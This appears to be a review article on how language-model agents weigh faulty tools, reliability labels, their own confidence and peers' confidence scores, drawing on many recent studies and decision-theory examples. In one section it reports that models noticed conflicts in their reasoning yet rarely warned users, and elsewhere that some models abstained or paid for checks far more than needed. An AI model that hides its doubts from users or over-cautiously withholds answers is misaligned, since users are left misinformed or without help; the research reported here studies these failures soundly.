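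Errors add up when an agent depends on several tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a literary fact, finding the matching number in a table and calculating with it. Accuracy was 98% to 99% with correct tools. When both tools were wrong, it fell to 20% for search with code and 26% for a sub-agent with code. These figures are close to those expected from the separate adoption rates. An agent that adopts 63% of the false facts and, independently, 53% of the false calculations would avoid both errors 17% of the time.

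An agent can recover if a faulty tool starts working again. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared good search results, misleading ones and none, without changing the agent's instructions. On questions that required several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45 out of 100 with good results, 22 with none, and 5 when every search returned passages from the wrong pages. It scored 39 when an early result was misleading but later ones could be correct. GPT-4o scored 53 without search results and 3 when every result was misleading. These are old models, and a tool that fails on every call is an extreme case, but both agents would have done much better by ignoring the search tool when all its results were misleading.

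### When the agent notices the error

Agents sometimes repeat a tool's output even after identifying it as suspicious in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind answers that adopted an error. In the arithmetic cases, Qwen3-235B with reasoning on mentioned a conflict in 96% and the correct value in 64%, but warned the user in only 7%. The smaller Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict in 88% and the correct value in 73%, and never warned the user.

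The count includes doubts about rounding or formatting, so these models hadn't necessarily detected that the tool was wrong. The researchers found a conflict in only 4% of GPT-5.4 mini's arithmetic cases, but they could see only summaries of its reasoning. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted an error from search or code included a warning, and most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer 30B.

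Nearly every model made more calls to the code executor when the executor's output was wrong, which suggests they were trying to check it. But the executor applied the same distortion throughout each problem, so running the same code again would reproduce the error. An agent could have detected the fault by printing a number it already knew, since even 1 would have come back wrong.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* also found that Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave to users. But the most common pattern was for a model to follow the document without mentioning any conflict. Models that pointed out a conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer.

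### Does a reliability label help?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents use stated reliability. They labeled each search result with a reliability rating of 0.10, 0.50, 0.95, "low" or "high", and added one sentence to the instructions: "When choosing your answer, consider the stated reliability of each search result." The search results supported the same wrong answers whatever the rating. They tested six of the 14 models: three from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini), Muse Glimmer 30B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-30B.

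| Reliability label | Average adoption rate | Change from no label, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | – |
| 0.10 | 71.5% | −2.5 |
| 0.50 | 71.8% | −2.2 |
| 0.95 | 73.7% | −0.4 |
| Low | 70.3% | −4.0 |
| High | 74.9% | +0.7 |

(The last column uses only questions where the agent saw the wrong answer both with and without the label, so it differs slightly from simple subtraction.)

A "low" label reduced error adoption by 4 points, while a "high" label had no clear effect. Both conditions included the extra instruction, so the difference between them is the best measure of whether agents used the rating. On matched questions, that difference was 4.4 points. All six models adopted more errors with "high" than with "low", by between 1 point (GPT-5.4 mini) and 7 points (GPT-OSS-20B). GPT-OSS-20B also adopted fewer errors with a "high" label than with no label, so the instruction itself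 may have made it more cautious.

Numerical ratings had even less effect than verbal ones. Results with ratings of 0.95 and 0.10 differed by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without the instruction to consider the ratings, no label had a clear effect.

At 0.10, the six models adopted the wrong answer 72% of the time. Some adoption is reasonable, since a claim with a 10% chance of being right may still be the best guess for an agent that has no idea of the answer. But these models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without searching, so if they had kept their own answer whenever it was right, they could have adopted the wrong one at most about 47% of the time.

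The agents may have had some reason to doubt the ratings. They weren't told where the ratings came from, and the results kept their original web domains, so a well-known news site could appear with a "low" label. Every result in a search also carried the same label, so the labels gave the agent no reason to choose one result over another. Agents that doubted the ratings could still have relied more on their own knowledge, but they mostly didn't.

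The researchers also labeled results by source, with an instruction to consider it. Adoption was about 72% for Wikipedia, Reuters and Reddit, and 71% for X. The agents therefore made almost no distinction between a news agency and a discussion forum. (The same study tested verification prompts, further training and changes to the models' internal activity, which a later section covers.)

### How often should a wrong tool win?

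How often an agent should override a tool depends on how often the tool is wrong and how accurate the agent is without it. A high adoption rate alone therefore doesn't prove that the agent relies on the tool too much. As in the opening example, following advice can be the right choice even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an agent has a calculation tool. Half of the agent's problems are easy and half are hard. Without the tool, it solves 99.9% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. The agent knows which problems are hard, but it can't tell from an answer whether the tool has failed. Its errors are independent of the tool's.

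When an agent and a tool disagree, the agent should go with whichever is more accurate on that kind of problem. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the agent should accept the tool's answer on problems hard enough that the agent is right less than 90% of the time, and keep its own answer on easier ones.

This policy produces overrides whenever the tool is wrong on a hard problem that the agent would have solved. Hard problems make up 35 of every 85 problems that the agent solves unaided, so the ideal override rate is 41%. The table repeats the calculation for other tools:

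| Tool's accuracy | Answer to use on easy problems | Answer to use on hard problems | Ideal override rate | Accuracy with this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Agent's | Agent's | 0% | 85% |
| 90% | Agent's | Tool's | 41% | 95% |
| 99% | Agent's | Tool's | 41% | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | Tool's | Tool's | 100% | 99.99% |

An override rate of 41% is ideal for the second and third tools, much too high for the first, and too low for the last. Whether the 33.5% rate that Yang and colleagues measured for code is appropriate depends on how reliable the agents should have expected the executor to be. Python almost never gets basic arithmetic wrong, so an agent in ordinary use should usually trust Python over its own mental arithmetic.

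But the agents in that study could often tell from the output that something was wrong. The product of two positive numbers can't be negative, for example, however reliable the tool normally is. Errors with a reversed sign still overrode 16% of correct answers overall, and more than 40% in GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-OSS-120B. These cases are much better evidence of over-reliance than the average override rate.

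Trusting search results can easily do more good than harm. Correct results raised the accuracy of the six models in the label test from about 53% to 94%. If search results were wrong 5% of the time and overrode correct answers at the measured rate of 67%, those overrides would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while correct results in the other 95% of cases would raise it by about 39.

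The same applies to a test in which a sub-agent reported on long documents. False reports led models to change 92% of the answers they had got right on their own. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models answered only 40% of these four-option questions correctly without a report. With correct reports, they answered 99% correctly.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) studied a tool that made its own mistakes, a network that predicted a paper's subject from its text and citations. A Qwen2.5-7B agent gave the same answer as the network 98% to 99% of the time. The agent could also request a score designed to flag likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made only one call and never checked the score.

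Following the network was still better than ignoring it. On three groups of papers, the network was right 30%, 44% and 71% of the time, while the agent alone was right 16%, 20% and 42% of the time. Choosing the best available answer for every paper would have added another 12 to 22 percentage points, but that requires knowing which answer is right. Wang and Vemuri estimated that four ordinary signs of uncertainty, such as the network's confidence, could recover at most about a third of that gain. The agent's failure to check was a mistake, but most of the accuracy it seemed to lose by deferring may have been impossible to recover.

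An agent therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often its information is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) uses such an estimate to combine documents with a model's own knowledge. On the altered ClashEval documents, this improved results by 36 points for a Qwen model and 16 for a Llama model. On housing-law questions, where the documents were right and the model's own knowledge was often wrong, the method did worse for Qwen than ordinary reading unless its initial estimate of the documents' reliability was high.

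Some models handle these trade-offs well when the prompt spells them out. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an imperfect partner, stating how the partner behaved and what each action cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62%, often because it was too cautious. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract if the partner had succeeded and a performance contract if it had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the performance contract after success and a guaranteed one after failure. Both models were right to choose more protection after a failure, but they chose more than they needed in both cases.

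### What tools do to an agent's confidence

A tool can also change how confident an agent is in its own answer. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one given extra training in using it. The study measured average confidence on questions that all three got wrong, so lower is better.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
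|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns some text, which may raise the model's confidence even when the text doesn't contain the answer.

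That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the type of question could explain part of the difference. Instructing the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so it may have become less confident partly because it was performing worse. Even if code has helped, a model is still badly overconfident when it is 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

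Some much stronger agents are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% on research questions but answered about 82% correctly. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. These results don't show that search caused the overconfidence, because there was no comparison without search.

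## Does knowing the odds help an agent decide when to seek more information?

Knowing the odds helps an agent that can reason about them, but in most tests so far it has raised payoffs only slightly. Without guidance, models often pay for checks that can't change their choice and fail to ask questions that could change it. Their own confidence affects when they abstain or search, but only loosely.

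### When information is worth its price

The proof that free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker compared the best expected payoff with a signal and the best without it. If the signal costs c, the agent should buy it when the difference exceeds the cost:

Σ P(k) × [ max over a of E(a|k) ] − max over a of [ Σ P(k) × E(a|k) ] > c.

Suppose a right answer to a two-option question earns 100 points, and the agent can pay for advice from someone whose errors are independent of its own. If the agent is already more confident than the adviser is accurate, it will keep its answer whatever the adviser says, so the advice is worth nothing. Otherwise it will adopt the adviser's answer whenever they disagree, and its chance of being right rises to the adviser's accuracy. The table gives the value of the advice in points:

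| Agent's confidence | Adviser right 70% of the time | Adviser right 95% of the time | Adviser always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| 80% | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 97% | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If consulting an adviser deducts 5 points, the 60% agent should consult any of these advisers, and the 97% agent should consult none, not even the infallible one. The 80% agent is less certain, but it shouldn't consult the 70% adviser, because disagreement would lower its confidence only to 63% and it would still give the same answer.

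The confidence at which an agent should stop checking depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on A earns 100 points if A is right and loses 900 if it is wrong, while doing nothing earns zero. Without advice, an agent that is 80% sure of A should do nothing. Advice from the 95% adviser is now worth 67 points instead of 15.

Signals that are worthless alone can also be valuable together. If two independent advisers, each 70% accurate, both disagree with the agent that is 80% confident, its confidence falls to 42% and it should switch answers. Consulting them is therefore worthwhile at up to about 1.9 points per adviser, provided the agent consults the second only when the first disagrees. An agent that looks only one consultation ahead would never consult the first.

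### Giving the agent an estimate

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) describe a method that first estimates how likely an agent is to succeed, or what it is likely to find, and puts the estimate in the agent's prompt. The agent then decides whether to gather more information. They tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The simplest test was a puzzle in which one of three boxes contained a prize. The model could guess a box or first check one, and each check reduced the prize by a stated proportion. When the prompt gave the probability for each box, the model followed the researchers' policy in 94% of puzzles with reasoning on and 20% with it off. Without the probabilities, it followed the policy in only 23% of puzzles even with reasoning on, but the policy requires those probabilities.

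The policy is to guess the likeliest box if its probability is higher than the share of the prize left after a check, and otherwise to check that box. This is optimal for two boxes but can check too often with three. For example, if the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and each check keeps 55% of the prize, guessing immediately earns 50% of the prize on average, while following the policy earns 43%.

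In a more realistic test, the agent answered questions from PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and could search once before answering. A right answer earned 1 point without a search and a stated fraction of a point, between 0.10 and 0.65, after one. The agent should search when

(fraction kept after a search) × (chance of being right after a search) ≥ (chance of being right now).

Searching every time gave 57.8% accuracy. If a correct answer after a search earns 0.6 of the full reward, the agent should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below about 35%.

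The model's stated confidence was useless for this comparison. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.618, or 62 percentage points. The model answered only 23% of the questions correctly without searching. If it was consistently overconfident, its stated confidence averaged around 84%, and an agent that relied on it would almost never search.

Ding and colleagues corrected the stated confidence levels with isotonic regression. This method uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that never falls and that maps each level of stated confidence to the share of answers that were right at that level. The correction reduced the calibration error to 0.029. To decide when to search, the agent needs estimates that are well calibrated and that also differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

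| Agent | Searches | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Decides with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Decides with reasoning and the estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning raised the reward by 0.039. Adding the estimate raised it by another 0.010, a gain small enough on 1,000 questions that chance may explain part of it. The estimate had a clearer effect on when the agent searched. With it, the agent searched much more when searching was cheap and less when it was expensive, while without it the agent responded only weakly to the price.

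The third test compared trained agents. Each had to read a data file without knowing three details of its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. It could test one detail at a time or run its code to see whether it worked, with a penalty for each test or run. File names gave clues, which a small separate model turned into probabilities. Its best guess for each detail was right about 67% of the time, which was as good as the clues allowed. If the details are independent, guessing all three succeeds about 30% of the time, so running the code before testing any details makes sense only when the penalty for a run is small.

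Reinforcement learning, in which the agent practiced the task and received the discounted reward, raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.259 for the agent without the estimate and from 0.240 to 0.268 for the agent with it. Both trained agents had seen the same files and could have learned what the file names implied. But the agent without the estimate did not learn when to skip testing. It always ran a test first, whatever the discounts, while the agent with the estimate sometimes ran its code straight away.

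### When an estimate doesn't help

Even exactly correct probabilities can lead to new mistakes. In 24 of their scenarios about imperfect partners, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six wrong decisions but got three wrong that had been right. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new mistakes. Most decisions were already right without the probabilities, so the models had more chances to make new mistakes than to correct old ones.

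An inaccurate estimate can waste money. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested a cheap second model that advised a strong coding agent at set decision points. The adviser's judgments were informative but miscalibrated, and it mostly made the agent recheck work that was already correct. Costs rose by 19% and the agent completed no more tasks, while a placebo adviser did as well at a lower cost.

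Uncertainty estimates may help most when an agent wants to explore but can't tell where it is uncertain. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they said they wanted to explore did not correlate with how new or how rare their choices were. A tool that estimated each option's uncertainty made both correlations positive.

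### Does a model's own confidence guide what it does?

Two studies of this question seem to disagree. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) concluded that confidence controls when models decline to answer. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often search, bet and respond to challenges in ways that contradict their confidence.

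In the first study, GPT-4o answered four-option factual questions, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the rescaled probabilities of the four answers. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain and a false warning that some might have no correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

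GPT-4o still chose poorly which questions to abstain on. When it had to answer every question, it was right on 63.7%. If it had picked the 56.6% it abstained on at random, it would have been right on 27.6% of the full set and wrong on 15.8%. It was actually right on 30.0% and wrong on 13.4%. Its confidence could have supported much better choices, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 90% of the time. The option to abstain also changed which answer the model favored on 18% of the questions, which complicates the comparison.

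Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity on other questions lowered its abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

This shows that the signal affects behavior, but the signal may reflect more than confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of abstaining. The difference between the sets could therefore include a general tendency to answer instead of abstain, and strengthening that tendency would reduce abstention almost by definition.

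The researchers also told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. A model that followed this instruction would, when 80% confident, answer at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Its decisions depended on both its confidence and the instruction, but it was far too cautious.

Pal and colleagues measured the confidence of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in one conversation and their behavior in another. In one test, a model could answer a trivia question directly or use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. In another, the model gave an answer and the user replied that the answer was wrong. A consistent model would search less and keep its answer more often as its confidence rose. The researchers scored consistency from −1 to +1, and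 most scores were positive but well short of 1. In the search test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small each scored about zero with one of the two confidence measures.

These scores are consistent with the first study, because confidence can predict abstention better than anything else the researchers tried and still leave most of the variation unexplained. Kumaran and colleagues also found that confidence stated in words correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4 with confidence from answer probabilities, yet each helped predict abstention independently. A choice can therefore fit one measure and seem inconsistent with the other. The challenge test also kept the model's first answer visible, which by itself makes some models more likely to stick to it.

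The betting results are harder to reconcile with the models' own estimates. The models estimated the probability of future events, then saw a prediction market's price and bet up to $100. No model bet on the side its estimate implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more often than not.

Learning from the market price doesn't justify this. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market prices it at 80%. The model should bet against the event because it is overpriced. If the model raises its estimate to 70% after seeing the price, the event is still overpriced, and the model should still bet against it. More likely, models sometimes bet on the more probable outcome instead of the underpriced one. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly in a warm-up with a fair coin, but that test couldn't reveal this mistake because heads and tails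 are equally probable.

Pal and colleagues thought the causes were probably both poor measures of confidence and inconsistent behavior. Later work at least partly supports inconsistent behavior as a cause. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in simple grid worlds often had more reliable internal representations of the situation and the value of their options than their choices reflected. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a similar gap in grid and online-shopping tasks, and finds that strengthening the internal signals of value improved the agents' behavior.

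### Paying for checks that can't matter

Chu and Huang included 74 scenarios in which a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, knowing that one of them might later be replaced. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of these. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, but GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the seven models to decline it.

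Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unneeded tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have changed the best decision. The purchases did have some logic, since all but one of the unneeded tests were of the partner who was certain to stay, whose results would remain relevant longest.

The same models also missed information worth having. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of 42 useful tests. Models did worse when the information came from ordinary work instead of a separate test. In one scenario, relying on a single adviser cost slightly more at first than reserving both advisers' routes (1.860 versus 1.837), but it showed whether that adviser was any good, which reduced the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 such scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol made the better first choice every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never.

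Seven of those scenarios had a matching version that offered the information as a paid audit. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven but never chose the more informative way of working. It seems to recognize information mainly when the prompt labels it as something to buy, so it can check too much and still explore too little.

### Asking people the right questions

People often leave important facts out of a request, and an agent has to work out which ones to ask about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. A simulated operator knew several facts that were missing from the records but answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent learned nothing by asking whether there were any other constraints.

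An optimization program computed how much each fact mattered. It scored a plan's loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that was at least twice as costly as the best or couldn't be carried out. The value of a fact was then

min over plans of [ the larger of the plan's losses with and without the fact ].

A value of zero means that the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so there is no reason to ask. This measure uses the worst case, while the buying rule uses an average, so the measure doesn't require the probability that the fact holds. Many of the important facts had a similar-sounding counterpart that didn't matter. In one task, it mattered that vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 had to return by 10:40.

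With every fact supplied, the four models' average losses were between 0.03 and 0.26. When they had to ask for facts, the losses of their first plans rose to between 0.60 and 0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. In the larger set of 17 complex tasks, they did not favor the important facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of what it needed.

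Choosing what to ask is difficult partly because the value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. In the vehicle task, the 10:00 return had a value of 0.353 to an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 to one that knew all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on rides had a value of 0 to the first agent and 0.141 to the second. An agent that judges each question separately can therefore ask the wrong ones, just as the 80% agent would never consult its first adviser. The tasks are also harder than many real conversations because the operator refuses to answer general questions.

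In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models apply the buying rule explicitly. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it works out how each possible answer would change those probabilities and how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the cost, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its cost.

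They tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task and price. The exceptions came when questions were expensive. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score on a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis:

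| Cost per question | Buying rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

An agent with accurate probabilities would never expect to lose by following this rule, because it could always ask nothing. The negative score in the last row therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. That error matters little when each question lowers the score only slightly, since most questions are worth asking anyway.

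### Do people buy the right amount?

People also buy the wrong amount of information, but in one experiment they mostly bought too little. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin, 2025), participants judged whether a job candidate had scored above a certain level on a test. Participants knew what share of the candidate's group had done so, either 40% or 60%, and could buy up to five imperfect signals about the candidate at 5 cents each.

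An ideal Bayesian would always have bought at least three signals. The median participant bought two, and in nearly a quarter of cases participants bought none. Participants misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% when the experimenters made them look at all five signals. Those who bought none also tended to start with more biased assessments, so they needed the information more than the others did.

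Seeing the group's exact success rate throughout was not enough for these participants to decide well when to seek more information. The tasks are too different to show whether people or models choose better overall. But in the model experiments, agents sometimes checked too much and sometimes too little, so telling an agent to check more, or less, would improve some of its decisions and make others worse.

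## Do groups of models gain from exchanging confidence scores?

Groups of models have gained a few percentage points of accuracy from exchanging confidence scores, but they may be able to get much of that gain without any exchange. Exchanging scores helps when models tend to give higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, and when they give each other's scores suitable weight. Small models have done poorly at both.

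Most of the experiments use *multi-agent debate*. Several models, or several copies of one model, first answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After two to five rounds, a vote usually decides the group's answer. In debates that use confidence scores, each answer comes with a score that the model states or the researchers calculate from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote.

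### When one confident model should outvote two

Suppose three models answer a two-option question. One answers A with 90% confidence, and the other two answer B with 60% confidence. A plain majority chooses B. If the models are calibrated and their errors are independent, the odds of A are

9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4,

which is a probability of 80%. A vote weighted by log-odds chooses A, by 2.20 to 0.81, and in cases like this it is right four times as often as the majority. Adding up the percentages would still choose B, by 120 to 90, so good scores can be wasted by a poor choice of weights.

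If the first model is overconfident and its "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time, the true probability of A is 40%. The weighted vote still chooses A, so it does worse than the majority. It beats the majority only if the first model's "90%" answers are right more than 69% of the time.

Even crude confidence weights can improve a vote among answers. In a small test in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Weighting the votes by its stated confidence beat a plain majority, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The model gave the 16 answers separately, so this gain involved no exchange of confidence scores.

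In a debate, each model has to weigh the answers itself. The two models that began at 60% for B should move to 80% for A after reading the other two answers, and the first model should drop to 80%. All three answers are then based on the same evidence, so another round should change nothing unless the models double-count it.

### Informative scores and receivers that use them

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) varied the quality of the scores and how receivers got them. Three copies of a small model debated for three rounds. In one version, the prompt showed a confidence from 1 to 10 beside each answer. In another, the researchers changed the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. They increased the attention on responses from confident copies and reduced it on the rest, so the receiver didn't have to interpret a number.

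The researchers calculated real scores from word probabilities. They also simulated perfect ones by marking every right answer as confident and every wrong one as unconfident. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model and scores | No scores | Scores in text | Scores through attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, real | 53% | 54% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, perfect | 53% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B, real | 63% | 63% | 64% |
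| Llama-3-8B, perfect | 63% | 67% | 72% |

The models' real confidence scores barely helped, however the receivers got them. When one answer was right and another wrong, the right one had the higher score only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Perfect scores helped more, but they raised accuracy by only 4 points when given as text, even though a receiver that trusted them completely could have been right whenever any of the three models was. The gain was therefore limited both by the quality of the real scores and by the receivers' failure to make full use of the scores they were given.

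The attention method works around the receiver's problem without solving it. With perfect scores, it nearly eliminated wrong answers whenever a right one was present, but it requires access to the model's internals. The models tested are old and small, and newer ones may make better use of a confidence score in the prompt.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, kept the debate the same and changed how well calibrated the scores were. GPT-4o mini debated with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The researchers corrected each model's scores with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. For a single model, this normally leaves the ranking of its answers unchanged, but it puts two models' scores on a common scale. These are the accuracies for the debates with Phi-4:

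| Questions | No scores | Word probabilities, raw | Word probabilities, calibrated | Stated, raw | Stated, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGGSM (arithmetic) | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

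Calibration made a clear difference on BIGGSM and, for scores from word probabilities, on MMLU, but almost none on MATH. The difference on MMLU may be because calibration more often gave the right model the higher score. When the models disagreed after one revision and one of them was right, the right model had the higher score in only 27 of 99 cases with raw scores, compared with 100 of 174 with calibrated scores.

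Calibrated stated scores raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.8 points over a debate without scores when Llama was the partner. A smaller test with all three models in one debate also found a gain, though not as large. Debate did not always improve accuracy. Phi-4 working alone scored 76.0% on BIGGSM, higher than in any of its debates.

### Training models to send and use scores

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models for both roles. They start from a simple theory that treats each model's belief as a tally. Suppose a model has 10 counts, 6 of them for the right answer, so it gives that answer a 60% probability. During the debate, it reads five answers and adds one count for each. If those answers are also right 60% of the time, it adds three right counts and two wrong ones on average, so debate leaves its average belief unchanged at 9/15, or 60%.

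If the model weights each answer by the confidence attached to it, say 0.8 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, it adds an average of 2.4 for the right answer and 1.0 for wrong ones. Its belief in the right answer then rises to about 8.4/13.4, or 63%. Zhu and colleagues proved that beliefs drift towards the right answer in this way if confidence is higher for right answers and the models receiving the answers weight them by confidence. The proof doesn't show that real models meet either condition.

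The training had two stages. The first rewarded models for confidence scores that matched whether their answers were right. The second gave them other models' answers and scores, and rewarded them for a correct revised answer with a well-calibrated score. The first stage worked fairly well. On hard questions, the chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one rose from 58% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B.

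The next table compares a majority vote over first answers, an ordinary debate, and a debate between trained models. Each group had five copies of one model.

| Questions | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Qwen, trained | Llama, vote | Llama, debate | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% | 84.7% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
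| HellaSwag | 76.2% | 69.8% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| MMLU | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| GPQA | 33.5% | 33.9% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 88.2% |

On average, trained debate beat ordinary debate by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama. But ordinary debate was usually worse than not debating, so trained debate beat a simple vote by only 1.3 and 2.5 points. The largest gains over the vote were on GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training.

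Some of this improvement could come from practice at revising answers, with or without scores. To check, the researchers trained another version without the confidence reward. Both versions started their debates from five answers, chosen from ten samples to differ as much as possible. The confidence reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Individual results ranged from −0.1 (Llama on GSM8K) to 5.2 (Qwen on CommonsenseQA). Untrained models that started from varied answers and exchanged no scores beat the vote by about 1 point or less.

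No version was trained only to express confidence or only to use it, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The models also may not have learned to weigh their peers' scores. During training, they began to ignore the other answers and just give their own. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which a model can produce without using the scores.

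### Confidence that outlasts the debate

A stronger model's confidence can also give its peers almost no information about whether it is right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a passage supported a claim. Each copy had a different role, such as skeptic or advocate, and read the others' arguments before the second round. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with being right.

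Keeping the same confidence can be reasonable when there is little new to learn from. The three copies had read the same passage, and most second-round arguments closely resembled what the group had already written. But first-round confidence was almost useless for telling right judgments from wrong ones. It was higher for a right judgment than for a wrong one 53.5% of the time, which rose to 60.6% after the exchange.

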